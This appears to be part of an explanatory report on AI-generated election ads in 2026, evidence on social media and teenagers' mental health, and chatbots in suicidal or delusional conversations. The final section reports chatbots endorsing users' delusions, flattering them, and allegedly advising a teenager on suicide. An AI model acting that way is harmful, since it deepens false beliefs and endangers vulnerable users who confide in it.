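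In early September 2026 Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Republican candidate for the US Senate, posted an advertisement featuring an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico. It showed him writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that Talarico never gave. The election was on 3 November, so the window did not open until 4 October.

### AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms

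The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, detected less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 campaign. For the 2026 midterms it kept a running list of ads made at least partly with AI.

| Date of count | Ads found | Spending | Ads that disclosed AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
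| 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 27% |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's own releases, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). The third comes from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported a final figure from the journalism institute Poynter that was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total.

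Campaign spending on AI-generated ads rose from $50,000 to $187 million in two years, doubling about every two months. At that pace it would reach about $700 billion in 2028, many times what campaigns spend on all advertising. The growth rate is so high mainly because spending started close to zero. Within 2026 the total doubled about every seven weeks, but political spending of every kind rises as an election approaches.

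The share of all advertising is a steadier measure. In late May, AI-generated ads accounted for about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on congressional and governors' races, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). AdImpact, which supplies the project's spending estimates, had forecast about $10.8 billion of political advertising for the whole cycle, of which $187 million would be a little under 2%.

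Part of the increase may come from better tracking, because the project described its AI tracking as a new line of analysis in 2026 and may have searched less thoroughly in 2024. This can't explain much of the rise. Even if the project had missed 99% of the 2024 spending, the true total would have been $5 million, and 2026 would still show a 37-fold increase. The 2026 total is also too low, because viewers can't always tell when an ad uses AI.

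Most of the ads carried no disclosure, and the true share is probably higher, because the researchers looked for AI ads partly by searching for disclaimers and so were more likely to find labelled ones. A better search for unlabelled ads may also explain some of the fall from 48% to 27%. A missing label was not always illegal, because only 30 states required some kind of disclaimer, their rules cover different material, and there was no federal rule. Sorting the 220 ads by the law of the state where each ran would be a simple first test of whether labelling laws work.

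### Whether spending measures harm

The $137 million total for AI-generated ads covers every use of AI, so it doesn't show how much campaigns spent on deceptive ads. Uses ranged from replacing stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, to imitating a candidate (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). One video shows Representative Josh Gottheimer boxing Donald Trump (Caldwell, 2026, *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*), and no viewer would have taken it for news.

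Spending totals also leave out fakes that spread for free, such as the videos Lockwood posted on social media. Six AI-generated ads attacking Talarico, from a group called Citizens for Sanity, had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June, and PolitiFact found most of them still on the group's X page. The Biden robocall would have added almost nothing to a spending total, though it was a plainer attempt to stop people voting than most of the ads on the list.

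Spending roughly measures exposure, because most of the money buys airtime. Showing harm would require evidence that the ads made viewers believe a falsehood or vote differently. Early signs point against such an effect. Republicans, who paid for 88% of the spending up to October, suffered heavy losses, and Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won. The headline of Javaid (2026) is *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

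One election result can't show whether the ads worked. Campaigns spend most on attacking strong opponents, and Talarico might have won by more without the ads. They may also have cost Republicans votes. In a poll reported in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical* (Shuham, 2026), about nine in ten of 1,568 likely voters called it completely unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said, even with a label. Talarico used the fakes in his own advertising, and one of his spots carried the line "Made by humans, not AI." But people often disapprove of attack ads and still remember them, so a poll about what is acceptable is weak evidence about what works.

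The slower harm is to trust. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may stop believing anything, and that candidates may have to spend time answering fabrications instead of explaining their plans. He also thinks a false claim can influence even people who know the video is AI-generated, in which case labels would help less than legislators hoped. Neither election results nor the spending total would reveal this damage, but a survey that asked the same questions about trust in political video every year could.

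### A false alarm or an early warning

For 2024 alone, there is a strong case that the warnings about election deepfakes were a false alarm. People with different interests counted deepfakes in several ways, and all got low numbers. The largest American rumours of that autumn, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI, as the security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact. States passed laws that courts then struck down, and similar warnings in 2019, 2020 and 2023 had not come true.

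Safeguards are a possible explanation for the gap between the warnings and what happened, as they were for the Ebola forecast. Meta said its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the main American candidates and President Biden in the month before the vote. But these refusals are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because many of the requests were probably jokes or harmless, and people with a serious purpose could use other tools.

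By October 2026, Axios had reported that the warnings about deepfakes "are coming true", as quoted in Political Wire's *The AI Attack-Ad Nightmare Is Coming True* (2026). Forged speeches by real candidates had become an ordinary part of expensive campaigns, and the tools were good enough for television. On this reading, the forecasters were wrong only about the timing. Ridout attributes the delay to campaigns adopting new technology slowly because they worry about how their own voters will react. If so, the small number of deepfakes in 2024 was weak evidence about how common they would eventually become, as the early part of an S-curve usually is.

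In 2024, people warned that deepfakes would deceive large numbers of people and distort elections. The deepfakes that appeared in 2026 were mostly advertisements from known sponsors, and many viewers recognised them as AI. The forecast that politicians would use deepfakes was right but early. Nobody has yet shown that deepfakes damaged elections in either year, although the evidence on trust is too thin to rule it out.

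Acting before 2024 had some benefit, because the California rulings came more than a year before the midterms and gave other states time to choose narrower laws. The benefit was small in practice, since nearly three-quarters of the AI-generated ads found by October 2026 had no disclaimer.

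## Social media and teenagers' mental health

Legislators did not act on social media until almost every teenager was using it, whereas they acted against election deepfakes when hardly any existed. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that 37% of American teenagers had a smartphone in 2012, and that 95% had or could use one by 2018. In 2023 the US Surgeon General reported that up to 95% of 13- to 17-year-olds used social media.

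These figures measure exposure to a product. Researchers still disagree about how much harm it caused, partly because it spread so fast. They usually measure a product's effects by comparing users with similar non-users. By the late 2010s few teenagers were still non-users, and those who were tended more often to have strict parents, little money or few friends, each of which can affect mental health by itself. The comparison would also miss any harm that social media did to non-users, who lost out too if their classmates stopped meeting in person because they talked online.

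### Depression rates after 2010

The case against social media began with a rise in teenage depression. In the US government's yearly survey on drug use and health, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 8.0% in 2010 to 15.7% in 2019, with most of the increase among girls. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, argued in The Atlantic in August 2017 that smartphones and social media were the likely cause. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, developed the argument in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). He holds that childhood shifted from play to phones between 2010 and 2015, reducing teenagers' sleep, attention and time with friends, and exposing girls in particular to constant comparison with others. He wants children kept off social media until they are 16.

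The timing fits, but many other things changed in those years, and part of the rise may come from changes in reporting. The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie studied hospital visits in New Jersey for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and attributed much of the increase among teenage girls to new advice that doctors should screen for depression and to a change in how hospitals coded such cases. Neither change can explain the rise in deaths. The suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose by 57% between 2007 and 2018, but that increase began just after the first iPhone went on sale, which is too early to fit Haidt's dates very well.

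### How strong the correlation is

If social media causes distress, teenagers who use it more should on average feel worse. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski tested this in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), using three large surveys of 355,358 teenagers in the United States and Britain. The answer varies slightly with how researchers define wellbeing and technology use and which other factors they adjust for, so Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of reasonable combinations and reported the whole range. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Eating potatoes regularly had almost as negative an association with wellbeing, and wearing glasses had a more negative one.

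Twenge, Haidt and others replied that this analysis mixed social media with television and girls with boys. For girls and social media alone, Haidt puts the correlation at 0.15 to 0.20, so social media use explains about 2% to 4% of the variation in their mental health.

A factor can explain little of the variation in depression and still be associated with a much higher risk of it. Suppose a tenth of teenagers use social media very heavily, and 20% of them are depressed, against 10% of everyone else. Heavy users then have double the risk, yet heavy use explains only about 0.9% of the variation in who is depressed. The potato comparison is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. The bigger weakness of these studies is that a correlation doesn't show which thing causes the other. Teenagers may spend more time online because they are depressed, and a survey taken once can't rule that out.

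### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The best causal evidence comes from the short period when some young people had a social network and similar ones did not. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges in stages over the next two and a half years. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched those dates with a long-running health survey of college students. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. This removes the effect of permanent differences between the colleges, such as richer students or better counselling.

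Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the distribution to about the 53rd percentile for poor mental health. Braghieri and colleagues estimated that this was roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. More students also reported that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The evidence suggested that Facebook had these effects because students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

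An average shift this small can still matter when it reaches everyone. If a certain score marks the worst-off 10% of a population, moving everybody by 0.085 standard deviations puts 11.6% past the same mark. Among the roughly 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17, that would be about 400,000 more people in serious difficulty. The Surgeon General's advisory cited the college study, but nobody has shown that its result applies to teenagers, and there are good reasons to doubt that it transfers directly. The students were adults, and the blog Statistical Modeling's *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that early Facebook had profiles and friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing. Today's apps could be worse for teenagers, or their effects could be quite different.

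### Experiments in giving up social media

Once social media was widespread, researchers could no longer study its arrival, but they could ask people to stop using it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly chosen American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations, close to the college figure.

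Attempts to combine such experiments have produced a long quarrel. Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt's website attacked the work in After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*. A companion critique, Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, sorted Ferguson's own numbers by how long people stayed away:

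| Length of the break | Average effect (positive means people felt better) |
|---|---|
| One day | −0.18 |
| One week | +0.02 |
| Several weeks | +0.20 |

The pattern is plausible, since people who give up a habit for a day may mainly notice that they miss it. Critics who regroup somebody else's data after seeing the result can find patterns that are not there, but other researchers reached a similar view. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions* (2025) concluded that a break should last at least a week, and perhaps about three weeks, to improve mental health.

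Results also depend on what the experimenters measured. Across ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants, cutting down on social media reduced symptoms of depression by about 0.25 standard deviations. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025), which covered ten studies of people who stopped completely, found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. Both results could be true if social media mostly affects people with symptoms of depression and barely changes the average person's daily mood.

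Almost none of this evidence concerns teenagers. All 32 trials in *The effects of social media restriction* (2025) used college students or adults, with an average age of 23. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who expected to feel better without Instagram may have reported feeling better for that reason.

A trial that takes one person off a network also differs from a measure that takes everyone off it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average college student in their experiment wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while other students stayed, but would have paid $28 to have everyone at the college leave together. An experiment on individuals could therefore find no benefit from quitting even where a whole school would gain from quitting together.

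### Odgers's objections

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, reviewed Haidt's book in the journal Nature in 2024. She wrote that hundreds of researchers, herself included, had looked for the large effects he described and had found a mixture of no associations, small ones and contradictory ones. She argued that studies following the same young people over time tended to show that those who already had mental health problems used social media more or differently. She also cited a comparison of 72 countries in which wellbeing did not fall consistently as Facebook spread.

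Her other objection is that a wrong diagnosis could do harm. She fears that a campaign against phones will draw attention away from the gun violence, poverty, discrimination and shortage of treatment that American teenagers also face. Haidt replied that following his advice would do little harm if he turned out to be wrong, and could be undone, whereas ignoring it could ruin a generation's health.

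The two sides agree more on the numbers than on what to do about them. Few of the estimates exceed a quarter of a standard deviation, and most are nearer a tenth. Odgers thinks a cause this weak cannot account for a near doubling of depression. Haidt thinks estimates of the effect on individuals miss the harm to a whole age group at once. The college study supports him a little, because it measured the effect on entire campuses, including students who never signed up, but that effect was still only 0.085 standard deviations. On present evidence, social media probably harms some teenagers, but it is much less likely to be the main reason for the rise in depression.

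In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences similarly concluded that the literature did not show social media changing adolescents' health at the population level.

### The American response

In his advisory of 23 May 2023, Surgeon General Vivek Murthy wrote that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children, which places the burden of proof on the companies. He did not claim that it caused the youth mental health crisis. An advisory has no legal force, and in June 2024 he asked Congress to require warning labels. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act 91 to 3 that July, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended.

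The courts acted faster than Congress. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on internal research at Meta, which owns Instagram, about the app's effect on teenage girls. Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, and thousands of families and school districts brought their own cases.

A Los Angeles jury decided the first of the family cases on 25 March 2026. It found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in the design of their apps and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used them compulsively since she was a small child. Half of the award was compensatory and half punitive, and Meta owed 70% of the total, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had returned a $375 million verdict against Meta in a case brought by the state.

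Judge Carolyn Kuhl denied Google and Meta a new trial on 9 June. The companies had argued that a 1996 law protected them because it shields websites from liability for users' posts, as Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports. Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the woman "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", as quoted in The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026). Google said it would appeal, and Meta expects a higher court to overturn the ruling.

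Meta settled with the states while the head of Instagram was testifying in a trial that had begun in Oakland on 18 August. The states had accused him of promoting a feature called "Take a Break" even though few teenagers used it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement on 26 August, hours after the parties filed it.

California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main terms, which apply to users under 18:

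- a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift;
- no notifications at night or during school hours by default;
- no displayed counts of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- checks to find users under 18, and removal of children under 13;
- an independent auditor who can report to the states.

The two hours cover Instagram and Facebook together, but The Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* explains that messaging and long videos don't count towards them. It puts the payment to the main group of states at between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion over ten years, with Texas receiving a further sum.

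The gap between those two figures depends on Meta's rivals. Meta will withhold about $5.3 billion unless YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and together pay a similar sum (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube all follow, the daily limit falls to an hour on each platform and lasts ten years instead of five. This is a kind of trigger, although it depends on what competitors do rather than how teenagers are faring. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the extra payments would ever come due, according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. She also worried about workarounds and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them.

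Florida stayed out of the Meta settlement because its attorney general thought the payments were far too small. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, from the conservative think tank AEI, collects objections that the settlement went too far. Some critics say the states used a lawsuit to obtain several terms that the First Amendment would have stopped a legislature from imposing.

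Meta has six months to change its products, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The limits should therefore reach teenagers by late February 2027, nine and a half years after Twenge's article.

### What the verdict and the settlement prove

The Los Angeles jurors heard weeks of evidence about one woman. They had to decide whether the companies' negligence was more likely than not a substantial cause of her harm, and California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree. Their verdict is evidence that such harm happens, but it can't show how many teenagers it happens to, and lawyers choose early test cases with care. The next plaintiff in the series, a minor from Florida, dropped the claims against Meta. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* treats this as a sign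 of litigation tactics more than of the strength of the remaining cases.

The settlement is weaker evidence of harm than a verdict would have been, because Meta admitted no wrongdoing and the judge did not decide whether its apps damage teenagers' health. In June she had refused to end the case early because the two sides still disputed facts that only a trial could resolve, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The trial lasted about a week and left those disputes unresolved. Individuals and schools can still sue.

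The size of the payment mostly reflects legal risk. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts thought unlikely or even impossible. But a company that saw a one in ten chance of losing $170 billion would have reason to pay $17 billion even if it were sure of its innocence. Spread over ten years, the maximum settlement payment is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. The settlement also gives researchers a large, sudden change in how much time teenagers can spend on two apps, which they have lacked until now. If the auditor's data become public, they could show more about whether the apps harm teenagers' mental health than the trial would have.

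### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

Australia chose a blunter measure, which since 10 December 2025 has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. eSafety, the regulator that enforces the rule, considers it to cover Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, YouTube, X, Reddit, Twitch and Kick. Companies can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty.

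Parliament had passed the law a year earlier, which gave researchers time to survey people before it took effect. Nobody did this before the laws on private sexual images. In November and December 2025, eSafety and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, and one parent of each. In March and April 2026 they surveyed about a quarter of the families again. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of the same 803 children, all still under 16, before and after the ban.

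| | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used TikTok in the past four weeks | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Parent unaware of the child's use (among children who used social media) | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

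Account ownership fell by a fifth, but most children kept using the platforms. About 13% of the children had an account before the ban and none afterwards, and three-quarters of that group still used a restricted platform without an account. TikTok accounts fell from 28.2% to 21.7%, while TikTok use barely changed. YouTube inflates the overall figure for use, because 74% of the children watched it and anyone can watch without logging in.

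Children could keep their accounts without elaborate workarounds. Half of those who still had one said the platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or over. Only 7% had used a virtual private network, software that hides a user's location. In some cases the age check gave the wrong result.

The most worrying result is the rise in parents who don't know their child is using an app. A child who uses an app in secret may be less willing to tell a parent about bullying or blackmail. eSafety suggests that some parents may assume the ban has worked, and that publicity before it began may have made parents unusually attentive in the first survey. The changes in what children think is normal are more encouraging for supporters of the ban, since the students in Bursztyn's study described pressure to join as part of the problem.

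Sleep, self-esteem, distress and general wellbeing did not change measurably. Most of the children (65%) said the ban had no effect on them, while 20% reported a negative effect and 12% a positive one. Before the ban, 44% had expected it to affect them negatively.

### What the Australian survey can show

The unchanged wellbeing scores are almost no evidence about whether social media harms children. Suppose that losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations, as much as the longest experiments found. Since account ownership fell by only about ten percentage points, average wellbeing would rise by 0.02 standard deviations. A survey of 803 children could reliably detect only changes of about 0.1 or more. The policy would have to remove more accounts before Australia could learn whether it works.

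The study has other limits. The ban covers the whole country, so there is no comparison group of similar Australian children without it, and any change might have happened anyway. The first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second took place in term time, which probably explains why children reported doing more homework in the second. The children were also about four months older by then, and older children are more likely to have accounts, so the ban may have removed slightly more accounts than the figures show. Some of the families came from volunteer panels. eSafety was also evaluating a law that it enforces, although outside academics reviewed the work and the results do not make the regulator look good.

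Other researchers have found similar results. In June 2026, one study found that more than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms, some through shared or alternative accounts, according to Australian Herald's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact*. In December, Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) described a study in JAMA Pediatrics of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15. Fifty-seven had lost an account, but 105 had kept or created at least one. The group spent about as much time on social media each day as a group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small, and 14- and 15-year-olds have the most reason to get around the ban.

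Meta reported removing 1,536,000 Australian accounts in the first year, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). This figure doesn't show how many children stopped using Meta's platforms, because one child can have several accounts and some open new ones after a removal. In eSafety's survey, 8.5% of the children who still had an account had opened a new one after losing the old.

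The Australian government defended the ban by comparing it with the minimum drinking age (iTnews, *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*, 2026). Many teenagers drink before they are 18, yet few people conclude that the law is pointless. The comparison is only partly fair, because shops ask for proof of age, whereas half of these children said their platforms had not asked for it. The government wants tougher enforcement (Stanciuc, *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice*, 2026). Opponents' challenges to the law were listed for court hearings in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts*, 2026).

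Better evidence is coming. eSafety's researchers collected a six-month survey in June and July 2026 but had not published it by early December. They planned further rounds for the end of 2026 and 2027. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* also describes plans to track phone use directly, with the families' consent, and to link the survey answers to school and health records. A formal review of the law should begin in 2027.

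### The countries that followed

Other governments acted before these results were published. In November 2025, before Australia's law took effect, Denmark's main parties agreed to bar under-15s from social media, though parents could grant exceptions from age 13. Malaysia's government also announced a ban for under-16s that month. France's National Assembly voted for an age limit of 15 in January 2026, six months before eSafety published the results of its three-month survey.

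Countries that copy a measure before anyone knows whether it works may repeat the weak age checks that left most Australian accounts in place. But together they could also produce better evidence than any one country can. If governments start their bans at different times and ask children the same questions beforehand, researchers can repeat the comparison that Braghieri and colleagues made between colleges. Australia's baseline survey took about two months, and its questions are available for others to use.

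## Suicidal and delusional conversations with chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2025 it had about 800 million weekly users. Studies of social media suffered because few teenage non-users were left to compare with users, and studies of chatbots may soon have the same problem. But researchers studying chatbots have one advantage, because users type out what troubles them and the company normally keeps the text.

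OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (a state of extreme energy and poor judgement).

### A tiny share of 800 million

Of 800 million people, 0.15% is 1.2 million and 0.07% is 560,000. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group, so adding the figures would count them more than once.

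A weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. If the same 1.2 million people had such conversations every week, the yearly total would also be 1.2 million. If they were different people each week, it would be 62 million, or nearly 8% of users.

Many of the 1.2 million may not be planning suicide, because false positives can outnumber real cases when something is this rare. This happened in Amazon's scans for abuse images. If OpenAI's software wrongly flagged one user in every 1,000, those mistakes would make up two-thirds of the total. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It did not publish how many false positives there were or how many people the software missed.

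### Later figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which gave no new shares for users in crisis. By September it had more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares from October 2025 still held, about 1.5 million people a week would now show signs of suicidal planning, and 700,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. That would be a 25% rise in eleven months, but all of it would come from growth in users, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT has become safer or more dangerous.

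Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for signs that Claude might be leading the user to false beliefs. It found severe potential for this in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The user was severely vulnerable in about one conversation in 300.

Anthropic's 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, regardless of how ChatGPT replied, while Anthropic counted conversations based on their possible effect on the user's beliefs.

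Sharma and colleagues also looked at Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm appeared to rise, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on customer satisfaction would not notice the problem.

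Anthropic also runs software on Claude that looks for talk of suicide and shows the user a banner with helplines. In December 2025 Anthropic published test scores for its models' replies, but not the share of users who saw the banner.

### How many would have been in crisis anyway

People became suicidal or delusional before chatbots existed, and any group of 800 million people includes many who are. To find out whether chatbots add to the number, researchers need the base rate, which is how common these problems would be without chatbots.

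Surveys offer a rough baseline. The US government asks adults about suicide in its yearly survey on drug use and health, and asks high school students in a separate survey. For psychosis, Moreno-Küstner and colleagues (2018) combined studies from many countries.

| Source | Who | What it counts | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT users worldwide | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a chat | One week | 0.15% |
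| US survey on drug use and health, 2023 | American adults | People who say they made a suicide plan | One year | 1.4% |
| US school survey, 2023 | American high school students | People who say they made a suicide plan | One year | 16% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT users worldwide | Possible signs of psychosis or mania in a chat | One week | 0.07% |
| Moreno-Küstner and colleagues, 2018 | General population | People with a psychotic disorder | One year | 0.4% |

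The American adult figure is nine times OpenAI's, but it covers a year rather than a week. If a period of planning typically lasted five or six weeks, about 0.15% of American adults would be planning suicide in any given week, matching OpenAI's figure. The two figures would still be hard to compare. Many people who plan suicide never tell a chatbot, which would make OpenAI's figure too low, while false positives would make it too high. ChatGPT's users also include teenagers, who report suicide plans far more often than adults, and people in countries where suicide is more or less common than in the United States.

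Psychotic disorders often last for years, so the share of people who have one in a given week should be close to the share who have one in a given year. Yet OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07%, which also includes mania, is only about a sixth of the yearly 0.4% in the general population. ChatGPT users are not necessarily healthier, because someone with a psychotic disorder may show no sign of it while asking for a recipe.

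OpenAI's figures are therefore about what one might expect if chatbots had no effect, but they would look much the same if chatbots did a lot of damage. If ChatGPT had brought on the symptoms of one in ten of the 560,000 people, it would have harmed 56,000. Without them, the weekly share would have been 0.063% instead of 0.07%, and no existing survey is precise enough to detect the difference.

Deaths present the same difficulty. About nine in every 100,000 people in the world die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide in a year, or 1,400 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. Some of them will have talked to it shortly before they died. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 5%, there would be 3,600 more or fewer deaths a year, but the world total would change by only half a percent.

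### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to kill himself (Arshad, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, 2025). OpenAI replied in November that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

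OpenAI's defence applies a base-rate argument to one person. But a chatbot can increase the danger to someone already at risk, and it can do harm in some replies even if it recommends a helpline in 100 others. A court can examine the whole conversation, so its judgment of this death would be better informed than one based on any survey. Like the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google, its decision would not show how common such cases are.

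By early 2026 a California court had combined 12 ChatGPT product liability cases into one proceeding. In the motion that led to it, lawyers described eight of the cases, five of which were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more complaints filed on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, who shared lawyers and used largely identical passages. One was a class action over children's data. The other four came from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners, who had already filed a dozen. Because so few organisations are behind the lawsuits, their number mostly reflects how active the lawyers are, and a regulator should not calculate a doubling time from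 it.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. This may be easier to prove than a claim that ChatGPT caused a particular death. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded by saying no system is perfect and pointing to its protections for teenagers.

### Reports from users and their families

Newspapers have called some of the other cases "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that the term is not a recognised diagnosis, and that most of the people described have delusions without other psychotic symptoms such as hallucinations. OpenAI's 0.07% figure does not distinguish delusions that involve a chatbot from other psychosis.

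*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 survey responses about mental health harms that people linked to chatbots. The researchers found delusions in 102 of them, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four reports mentioned a death by suicide. About a third of all the reports mentioned earlier mental illness, but others may have left it out.

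The most common delusion, in 47 cases, was that the AI was conscious. This doesn't show that the AI caused the illness, since delusions have long involved the technology of their day, such as radio or television.

Chat logs are better evidence of what happens in these conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers about 391,000 messages from the chats of 19 people who had fallen into delusional thinking, an average of more than 20,000 each. Around half the logs involved made-up scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and around half involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Most of the chats were with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers also found flattery and delusions in chats with its successor, GPT-5. They did not have enough data to say whether GPT-5 was better.

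Chatbots can also cause harm by replacing conversations with people who could help. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Nobody can know whether she would otherwise have told one of them. If she would have, the chatbot may have kept her from getting help. If not, her conversations with it were the only place where anyone could have detected the danger.

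All of these sources are one-sided. People who think a chatbot harmed them may answer a survey or call a lawyer, but people who felt better after talking to one have no reason to do either. If ChatGPT made matters worse for 12,000 of the 1.2 million people and better for 24,000, courts and newspapers would hear almost entirely about the 12,000.

### Trials and evidence of benefit

A few studies have looked for benefits. In a 2024 study by Maples and colleagues, 30 of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika said it had stopped them from having suicidal thoughts or acting on them. Like the harm survey, this study relied on existing users' own judgments of the chatbot's effect. Anthropic found in 2025 that people's messages tended to become more positive during supportive conversations with Claude, but their mood at the end of a chat doesn't show how they felt a week later.

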